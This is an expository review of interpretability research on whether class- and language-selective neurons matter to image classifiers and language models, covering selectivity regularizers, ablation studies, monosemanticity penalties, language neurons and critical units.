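Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, called a regularizer, to the usual classification loss:

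loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity, a positive α encourages it, and an α of 0 gives ordinary training. The researchers measured selectivity with the class selectivity index, partly because it is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that later layers wouldn't dominate just because they have more units. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective for their own classes.

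The size of α determines how much accuracy training trades for a change in selectivity. Suppose mean selectivity falls from 0.35 to 0.22. With an α of −1, this lowers the loss by 0.13, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct class by 1.14 on every image. With an α of −20, it lowers the loss by 2.6, which is equivalent to multiplying that probability by about 13.

### Less selectivity, more selectivity

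Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. Their main results are for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| α | Mean selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at 0 |
| Below −3.5 | Below 0.10 | Increasingly worse |
| +5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

The two-point gain at −1 far exceeds the margins of error, which were below 0.2 points. The network had therefore learned more selectivity than was good for its performance, and could lose about two thirds of that selectivity before performing worse than normal.

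Lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the losses were small. In ResNet20, selectivity fell 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy and 20-fold with a loss of about 2 points. In a version of VGG16, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by half a point and a tenfold cut by about one point.

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, 0.1, caused a significant drop. Two side effects do not seem to fully explain the lower accuracy. First, ResNet20 developed many dead units. Leavitt and Morcos replaced its ReLUs with "leaky" ones, which let a fraction of each negative value through so that units can recover. The dead units disappeared, but accuracy still fell. Second, a unit can reach a high index by responding to almost no images. But most units in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 percent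 of images when the network had already lost 5 points of accuracy.

The effects also depended on the layer. When the researchers discouraged selectivity in only the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20. When they did so in only the last three, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point in ResNet18 and fell in ResNet20. Class selectivity thus seems least useful in early layers, where it was also negatively linked with importance in the 2018 ablations on CIFAR-10.

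### Could the selectivity have moved elsewhere?

A network might reduce the penalty by spreading selectivity over combinations of units. Suppose one unit responds only to cats and another only to dogs, so each has an index of 1. The network could replace them with a unit P, which outputs 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and a unit Q, which outputs 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. Each new unit has an index of only 0.33, but the network loses no information, because the next layer can still separate the two classes. For example, it can compute 2P − Q, which is 3 for cats and 0 for dogs.

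Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only mixed the units. The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how far two sets of activations differ after allowing for any reversible linear mixing of the units. If the penalty had only mixed the units, a low-selectivity network should be about as similar to a normal network as to another low-selectivity network from a different random start. It was significantly less similar to the normal network at every setting except the weakest in ResNet18. This shows that the penalty did more than mix the units, but it does not show that the additional change was in selectivity.

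In the second check, the researchers searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest mean selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the networks had lost selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because the output layer identifies classes from weighted sums of the final units, and those sums have to separate the classes.

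### One setting for every unit

The regularizer changes all the units together, so the experiment doesn't test any particular filter on its own. Mean selectivity can also be low even when a few units are highly selective. A mean of 0.22 could come from units that all score 0.22, or from a tenth of the units scoring 0.9 and the rest about 0.14. In the second case, the network might still depend heavily on its few selective units. The 20-fold cut in ResNet20 limits this possibility more, because with a mean of about 0.01, at most about 1 percent of units could have an index of 1.

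Leavitt and Morcos reported overall accuracy, not accuracy on each class, so a few classes may have suffered while others gained. Their data sets also had equal numbers of images per class, so their result doesn't test whether rare classes need selective units. Repeating the experiment on unbalanced data and recording accuracy for each class would address both questions.

### Selectivity in the first epochs

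Leavitt and Morcos asked why networks learn selectivity if they can do without most of it. They raised the question in Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary of their work for general readers. Both later joined a study that looked for the answer early in training, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023). It followed ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. ResNet-50 has four main groups of layers, or modules, which are numbered 4 to 7 in the study.

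Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs and levelled off in modules 4 to 6, but stayed high in module 7, the last. The final values were about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, 0.4 in module 6 and 0.7 in module 7.

The researchers then ablated increasing numbers of channels, one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the fully trained network, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random in modules 4 to 6, and more damage in module 7. If the researchers ranked all the channels of a module together, differences between its layers may have contributed to these results. In module 7, for example, the later layers are more selective, so more of the channels removed early would have been those nearest the output.

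Removing selective channels did more damage in the first epochs than later in training, most clearly in module 6. Even in those epochs, it did less damage than removing random channels from the same module. Selective channels were therefore "more important early in training" only compared with their own later importance.

To test whether the early peak matters for learning, Ranadive and colleagues discouraged selectivity in modules 4 to 6 with an α of −20. They varied when the suppression started and, in one experiment, switched it off after four epochs:

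| Suppression | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Almost none |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by epoch 20 |

They conclude that selective units are necessary during a critical period at the start of training. The first two rows support this, but the third weakens it, because a network that missed the peak eventually caught up. The harm lasted only when suppression started at the beginning of training and never stopped.

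Encouraging selectivity in the early epochs did not help either. Accuracy fell whether the researchers did so for four epochs or for only one.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so all its layers start by learning the same crude shortcuts for telling the classes apart. They found that activations in early and late modules were much more similar in the first epochs than later, which fits their explanation of why the peak appears. However, they say they do not know how the peak helps training.

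### Strength and timing

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty throughout training and found the best accuracy in ResNet18 at an α of −1. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the same α from epoch 0, accuracy hardly changed. Starting early began to do more harm than starting late at −5, and the difference was large at −10 and −20. Suppressing selectivity therefore does substantial harm only when the suppression is strong and applied during the first epoch.

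However, the two-point gain did not reappear in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues left the last module alone and ran most of these comparisons for only 20 epochs, so they may have missed a small improvement. But the evidence that less selectivity improves accuracy comes from one network on one data set.

Networks also differ in how much suppression they can take before losing accuracy. ResNet18's accuracy began to fall once α went below −3.5, whereas ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 lost little accuracy until α reached −30. An α of −20 is very strong at the start of training on ImageNet. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, and at this α a mean selectivity of 0.35 would add another 7. Training could then lower the loss as much by making channels respond alike to every class as by learning to tell the classes apart.

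Having few images per class in each batch may have made this worse. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each training batch, and their Tiny ImageNet batches contained about 20 images per class. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes, so most classes in a batch would have had only one image. If they also calculated the index for each batch, the penalty discouraged channels from responding differently to any two images, not only to different classes. Some of the harm may then have come from losing useful variation of every kind. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes extending the method to data with many classes as an open problem.

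### Distorted and adversarial images

In that paper, Leavitt and Morcos mainly studied whether selectivity affects how well a network copes with altered images. They first tested networks on photographs with distortions such as blur and noise. In ResNet18, an α of −2 raised average accuracy on distorted Tiny ImageNet pictures from 13.5 to 17 percent, with gains for all 15 kinds of distortion. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of 19 kinds in a distorted version of CIFAR-10. The results were similar after they adjusted for differences in accuracy on undistorted images. Encouraging selectivity either had no effect or made networks cope less well with the distortions.

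Adversarial images gave the opposite result. These contain small changes that an attacker calculates from the network's own gradients to cause a mistake. Networks with lower selectivity were easier to fool, and those with higher selectivity generally stayed more accurate as the changes grew larger.

Leavitt and Morcos traced the difference to how units react to changes in the image. In low-selectivity networks, a small change to the image altered the output more, and the units' reactions varied less in size from image to image and from unit to unit. An attacker can therefore rely on more units to respond. The effects of any change also spread over more independent directions of activation in these networks, especially in early layers. Adversarial changes spread over more directions than ordinary distortions did.

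Training networks to be more robust also changed their selectivity. A technique that improves robustness to ordinary distortions lowered selectivity, while training on adversarial images raised it. The best level of selectivity therefore depends partly on the kinds of images the network will process.

### Assigning filters to classes

Other researchers have raised selectivity by a different route, with less damage. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, encouraged each filter in the last convolutional layer to serve only one or a few classes. They used a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of filter and class:

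1. In some epochs, multiply each filter's output by its number for the image's true class, so that the filter contributes only to classes with a high number.
2. Adjust the numbers along with the network's weights, and penalise the table's total so that most numbers shrink towards zero.
3. In the other epochs, train the network normally, without the table.
4. Leave the table out when testing.

In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the average mutual information between a filter and its best class rose from 0.112 to 0.160. Accuracy was 91.92 percent, compared with 91.69 percent with ordinary training. The difference of 23 images out of 10,000 could easily be chance, so the method seems to have made filters more specific without helping or hurting accuracy.

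Leavitt and Morcos, by contrast, found an immediate drop when they encouraged selectivity in only the last three layers, so the layers' position can't be the whole explanation. The table may help by letting similar classes share filters and letting some classes have more filters than others, and the epochs of normal training may repair some of the damage. The two studies also used different measures, so Liang and colleagues' filters may not have had an especially high class selectivity index.

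*Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that learn without passing errors backwards through their layers. On CIFAR-10, learning which channels to assign to which classes gave higher accuracy than fixing the groups in advance. Both versions tied channels to classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether class-specific channels themselves improve accuracy.

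### Training for or against single-concept neurons

A similar debate concerns monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single concept that need not be an output class. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer such neurons. As evidence, they silenced neurons that respond to French in language models of different sizes and found that the loss on French text rose less in larger models. But this may be because larger models have more neurons that can process French.

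One method for discouraging monosemantic neurons during training uses a score that is quick to calculate. It divides the squared distance of a neuron's activation from its mean by the neuron's variance. This measures how unusual an activation is, not what caused it. A neuron that switches on for 1 percent of inputs scores 99 each time it does, whether those inputs share one concept or come from ten unrelated ones.

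Setting the highest-scoring neurons to their means was counterproductive because training then pushed the underlying activations further from the mean, so the researchers also reversed the gradient for those neurons. With this method, the average score of BERT, a language model, rose from 79.6 to 80.2 on a collection of language tests. Two of the nine results accounted for about three quarters of that gain. A small image transformer improved from 80.9 to 81.1 percent on ImageNet. In a check on a larger version, each update lowered the monosemanticity score by only 0.013 percent, compared with 0.003 percent in ordinary training. These changes are so small that it is hard to attribute the gains to lower monosemanticity.

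Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, instead applied the intervention during the main training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They penalised the highest-scoring 2 percent of neurons in two middle layers. Across three question-answering tests, the penalised models scored about 2 percent higher, in relative terms, than normal ones. Dropout, their control, matched the penalty in one of the six comparisons and did worse in the other five.

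The models received only a tenth of their usual training, and all scored below 25 percent on the hardest test, roughly what random guessing would achieve. About half of the smallest model's gain without worked examples came from that test. The evidence against monosemantic neurons is therefore weak.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, take the opposite position. They point out that monosemanticity does not fall steadily as models get larger. By one estimate, larger GPT-2 models had more of it than a medium-sized one. They also added a penalty on correlated activations while training Llama models to prefer some answers over others. On a test of avoiding toxic text, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44 to 56 percent in one Llama 2 model and from 30 to 43 percent in another, but only from 56 to 57 percent in a Llama 3 model.

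These gains are larger, but monosemanticity probably did not cause them. Yan and colleagues measured it by how much a layer's activations differed between inputs. Rotating the activations, as in the Network Dissection experiment, would leave those differences unchanged but make every single-concept neuron respond to a mixture of concepts. Their results suggest that more varied activations help this kind of training, whether or not individual neurons represent single concepts.

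Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, provide better evidence for a benefit, at least when data are unreliable. They trained ResNet-18 networks on images without labels, then trained a simple classifier on each network's final features. In one version, they allowed only non-negative features, which makes most features respond almost exclusively to one class. They then gave some of the classifier's training images wrong labels:

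| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% |

These figures are for 100 ImageNet classes. Learning is still possible when 90 percent of the labels are wrong because the errors are spread over 99 classes, so the correct label is still about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. Adding a sparse autoencoder after ordinary training also helped, but less. On CIFAR-100, the non-negative features did slightly worse with correct labels (52.8 against 54.5 percent) but better at every level of label error.

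Both methods also improved accuracy on images with added noise, whereas Leavitt and Morcos found that noise did less harm to networks with lower class selectivity. But Zhang and colleagues changed only the features that feed the classifier, while Leavitt and Morcos changed every convolutional layer, and in their earlier work the benefits of low selectivity came mainly from the first layers. Non-negative features are also sparser (fewer are active for each image), which could by itself make a classifier less likely to memorise wrong labels. Comparing features that respond to one concept with equally sparse features that respond to several would separate the effect of selectivity from that of sparsity.

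## Selective and important neurons in language models

In a language model, the closest counterpart to a filter is a neuron in one of the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed set of values by this activation and adds them to the model's running total. A neuron has one activation per token instead of a feature map, and it can be selective for a language, a topic or a particular next token instead of a class.

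Researchers usually measure the damage from removing neurons using the loss or perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

### Early results on sentiment and grammar

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described a "sentiment neuron" in a language model that generated reviews. The neuron's activation indicated whether a review was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron in 2019, the effects were mixed, so its selectivity did not show that the model depended on it.

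*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) studies a direction, or weighted combination of activations, instead of one neuron. Removing a sentiment direction made a classifier worse at recognising sentiment in three language models, by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions did not. However, the classifier took its input from the same layer where the direction was removed, so the drop shows that the classifier relied on the direction, but not that the model does.

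*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its emotion score measures the model's activations rather than the emotion in the text it generates. Zeroing the top two to four emotion neurons in each layer sharply lowered this score, and zeroing up to 128 lowered it only slightly more.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied translation models built from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They ranked the models' neurons in two ways. For the first ranking, they trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as a word's part of speech, and put the neurons with the largest classifier weights first. For the second, they trained three models on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, because they expected different models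 to learn the same important neurons.

Removing the top 50 neurons in the second ranking, 2.5 percent of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. Removing neurons in order of their linguistic selectivity lowered it by an amount in between. The selective neurons mattered more than the least important ones, but the experiment didn't include removal in random order, so it doesn't show that they mattered more than average.

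### Neurons that respond to one language

Recent work on selective neurons has concentrated on selectivity for particular languages. A common measure, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language. It scales these rates so that they add up to one and computes their entropy. With seven languages, a neuron that is positive for 30 percent of Chinese tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.08 bits, out of a maximum of 2.81. A neuron that is positive equally often in every language scores the maximum even if its activations are ten times as large for Chinese as for the others.

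Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared neurons selected by this measure with neurons selected by their contribution to the model's predictions. To estimate the contributions, they traced the output score backwards through the model, much as Achtibat and colleagues did for image filters. They chose neurons whose contributions in one language were mostly small but occasionally very large. They then zeroed each set in Llama-2-7B and tested the model in the target language. The table gives accuracy in percent:

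| Target language | Intact model | Selected by activation | Selected by contribution | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 | 42.5 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 22.3 | 36.0 |

In all three languages, removing the neurons selected by activation did less damage than removing random ones. Selecting by contribution worked much better for English and Vietnamese, but for Chinese, removing the neurons selected this way also did less damage than removing random ones.

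Le and Li conclude that the neurons selected by contribution favour one language but also serve others. All three tests offer four answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. The English results are weak evidence that the neurons favour one language, because removing the "English" neurons eliminated 53 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy in English, but 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese. The Vietnamese neurons were more specific. Without them, the model fell below chance in Vietnamese but kept about half of its above-chance accuracy in English and a third in Chinese.

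*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to select neurons by activation that also uses the size of the activations:

1. Record the distribution of the neuron's activations in each of seven languages.
2. Measure the overlap between every pair of distributions, from 0 for none to 1 for identical ones.
3. Divide the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible.
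4. If that overlap is below a threshold, assign the neuron to the smaller group.

The researchers ablated the neurons for each language in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing their activations with their mean activation on the other languages. This raised the loss on the neurons' own language by 1.20 on average and on other languages by 0.006. Ablating the English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which more than quadruples perplexity. Ablating the neurons that two older methods selected for English had no measurable effect. About two thirds of the new method's English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so a method that counts only positive activations would miss them.

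The method selects neurons whose activations differ between languages, so replacing an activation with the mean for other languages changes it by an unusually large amount. As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by only 0.013, and by the same amount in every language on average, so the size of the change cannot explain the result.

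The replacement value may still cause some of the damage. It is typical of other languages, so later layers may process English text as if it were in another language. This would be an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. In another experiment, making the same replacement and activating the target language's neurons often made the model switch from English to that language. Loss could therefore rise because the model predicts text in the wrong language, even if it has lost little information about English.

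The damage also lowered the model's accuracy on a reading test in the target language by an average of 4.9 points, or 22 percent of its margin above chance. Average accuracy in the other languages hardly changed.

### Neurons that serve several languages

Chinese was an exception, because removing the neurons assigned only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.01. But 93 percent of the neurons the method linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages, most often Japanese. Removing 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The researchers attribute this overlap to the characters the two writing systems share. Someone who looked only for neurons specific to one language would wrongly conclude that almost no neurons mattered for Chinese.

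*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) gives further evidence that a language's script matters. Some neurons were selective for a language even when its words were out of order. Zeroing these neurons for Hindi in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity to almost 2.8 times its original value. Zeroing neurons that were selective only when the words were in order had weaker effects, and it lowered perplexity in English and French. Many important language neurons may therefore respond more to characters and common word fragments than to grammar.

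*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed weights instead of neurons. Zeroing weights that were important mainly to one language caused more selective damage than zeroing weights important to all three languages in the study. The researchers chose both sets by importance, so the result doesn't show whether selective activation predicts importance.

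### The audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an August 2026 audit, Wu, Zhao and Chen directly tested how the method of choosing language neurons affects the result. They studied 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 Chinese sentences and their English counterparts, choosing neurons with 32 sentences in each language and measuring the damage with the other 12.

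Their main ranking used the average size of each neuron's gradient times its activation, the quick estimate of ablation damage described earlier. They zeroed the top fraction of neurons for each language and measured the loss on both languages. Each set's selectivity score was the damage to its own language minus the damage to the other.

They repeated the test in nine of the models after ranking neurons by how much more strongly they fired for one language than for the other. The table shows how many models had a significantly positive score:

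| Neurons removed | Ranked by gradient × activation | Ranked by firing strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 of 17 | 7 of 9 |
| English | 5 of 17 | 7 of 9 |

Under the first ranking, models seem to have specific neurons for Chinese but usually not for English. The second ranking gives equal counts for the two languages, so the asymmetry disappears, although Wu and colleagues say that it "flips". Under both rankings, most models have some neurons whose removal damages one language more than the other. Which language has them, and how specific they are, depends on the ranking.

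Some of the asymmetry may arise because ablation damages performance on Chinese more easily. Suppose any ablation raises the loss on Chinese by 4 more than it raises the loss on English. Chinese neurons would then score +4 and English neurons −4, even if neither set mattered especially for its own language. Adding the two scores cancels this difference. With the gradient-based ranking, the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so the greater vulnerability of Chinese cannot explain the whole result. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the scores were +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, which add up to 4.6.

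The scores may also be linked to how common a language is in the training data. Chinese scores ranged from 1.0 to 3.3 in the seven Qwen models and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the other ten. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, probably used a larger share of Chinese text. The sum of the Chinese and English scores was also lower in the Qwen models, averaging 3.1 compared with 6.5 in the others. Models may therefore use more specialised neurons for a language that is rarer in their training data. But the model families differ in many other ways, including how they divide Chinese text into tokens, and the audit did not measure how much Chinese text each model was trained on.

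The selection method affected other results too. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily as the number grew. In every model, a ranking that allowed curved relationships identified neurons that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range.

Neurons can also look more selective in the data used to choose them than in new examples. In a typical model, the most selective neurons' activations for a concept and for other text differed by about 6 standard deviations in the original data, but by about 2 in new examples. Forcing one of these neurons to be active made the model write worse text but didn't make it write about the concept.

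### Critical neurons

A few units affect almost everything a language model does. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for them in 21 models. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

This took between 3 and 45 units, depending on the model. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to more than 10²¹. After similar ablations, three models with about 70 billion parameters each scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. When asked for the capital of France, one of them printed a row of backslashes.

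These units differ from the language neurons described above. Most are at the final step of a feed-forward layer, where each unit adds up contributions from all of the layer's ordinary neurons. Zeroing units at earlier steps of the layer did much less damage. In three small models, perplexity stayed below 500 after the 1,000 highest-ranked of these earlier units were zeroed, but rose to hundreds of thousands or more after zeroing just three or four critical units.

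Qin and colleagues did not measure whether the critical units were selective. In one 70-billion-parameter model, they found the same three units with each of 16 texts, including news, biographies and encyclopedia articles in five languages. This makes it unlikely that the units serve only one language or topic. But the test shows only that the same units react strongly to noise each time. Their activations could still differ between languages.

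The units seemed almost harmless when removed separately. Llama-3.2-1B has four:

| Critical units removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | About 1.6 million |

Removing the four units one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.09, but removing all four together raised it by 11.4. Ranking the units by the effect of ablating each one alone would have missed their joint importance, as would many methods that estimate that effect. In three larger models, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons chosen by gradients or activation strength raised perplexity only modestly.

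Another experiment raises doubts about whether the model depends on the information in these units. In Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity rose from 5.5 to 3.9 million when Qin and colleagues set the critical activations to zero, but only to 25.8 when they reversed the activations' signs. If the signs carried essential information, reversing them should have done more damage. The model may mainly depend on having large values at these positions, perhaps to keep later calculations within their normal range. The researchers ruled out rounding errors, but not this explanation. Replacing each activation with its mean would help show whether the model depends on the information in the units or only on a typical value.

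### Small groups that carry out one behaviour

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without first choosing which behaviours to study. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million pieces of text and multiplied each neuron's gradient by its activation at the last token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected. An algorithm then divided the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities.

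They tested each community on new texts by comparing the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an ablation. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50 percent, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it has fallen to 82 percent. A community had to pass three tests in at least one layer:

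| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All others, except a few that are important for many texts | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All, with the same exceptions | At least 0.7 |

The third test is needed because some layers hardly affect a prediction. Any group of neurons in such a layer would seem sufficient, since removing all of the layer's neurons would hardly change the prediction.

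For 10.3 percent of the new texts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests. Requiring the same community to pass across at least 12 layers lowered the share to 3.3 percent. In a smaller comparison, the communities covered 9.9 percent of texts, while shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent. Most predictions remain unexplained, either because they depend on many neurons or because the method missed the right groups.

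One community of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. For example, removing the community changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing it caused a median divergence of 4.99, compared with almost zero for six random neurons. When the researchers kept only these six neurons and four generally important ones, out of 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers that contain the community, the median divergence was 0.053.

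The community's importance is highly specific. Of the texts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7 percent ended in "an". Its neurons may still be active on other texts.

Shilov and colleagues also tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 texts, with nearly all the other neurons in those layers already zeroed. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference. Removing the two strongest together raised the divergence from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. The neurons seem to partly back each other up. A community that copies names from earlier in the text is less redundant, because removing one of its seven neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

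These two cases give mixed evidence for the idea that common features have more copies than rare ones. Choosing a word after "an" is a common task with redundant neurons, but copying a name is also common and can depend on a single neuron. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models have small groups of neurons dedicated to frequent tasks that need precise answers. They acknowledge that their method finds frequent tasks more easily.

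The choice of ranking mattered here too. Communities built from activation strength alone had a coverage of only 2.7 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for gradients alone and 9.9 percent for gradient times activation. The 2.7 percent was slightly below the coverage of the shuffled communities, though these had an advantage because they contained neurons already chosen by the best method. Even so, strong activation is clearly a poor way to find groups of neurons that affect a prediction.

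### Comparison with image filters

Several findings from image networks also appear in language models. Selective activation is an unreliable guide to importance, and damage to one language can be large even when other languages are hardly affected. Removing units one at a time can also miss importance that appears only when several are removed together, as with the critical units and the "an" community.

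The language studies lack the main comparison made in the image studies. They remove a selected set of neurons, so they do not show whether damage rises steadily with selectivity across all the neurons in a layer. They also do not test whether removing the most selective and most active neurons does the most damage, as Hayne and colleagues found for image classes. A researcher could apply the same four-by-four grid to languages, using mean as well as zero ablation.

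Evidence about neurons selective for a topic is particularly weak. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, zeroed neurons that were active on medical text. Scores on medical tests fell by 20 percent when they zeroed the top 1 percent of these neurons, and by 93 percent when they zeroed all of them. But many of these neurons may be active on any text, and only a comparison with tests in other subjects could show whether the damage was specific to medicine.

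Researchers have also not shown whether language models need to learn language-selective neurons. The training experiments described earlier discouraged neurons that seemed to respond to single concepts, not neurons that respond to one language. A direct test would penalise differences in activation between languages during training and measure the loss on each language. Varying the amount of text in each language would also show whether rarer languages depend more on specialised neurons. The lower scores in the Qwen models suggest that they do, but the studies of rare-token neurons left this question open.
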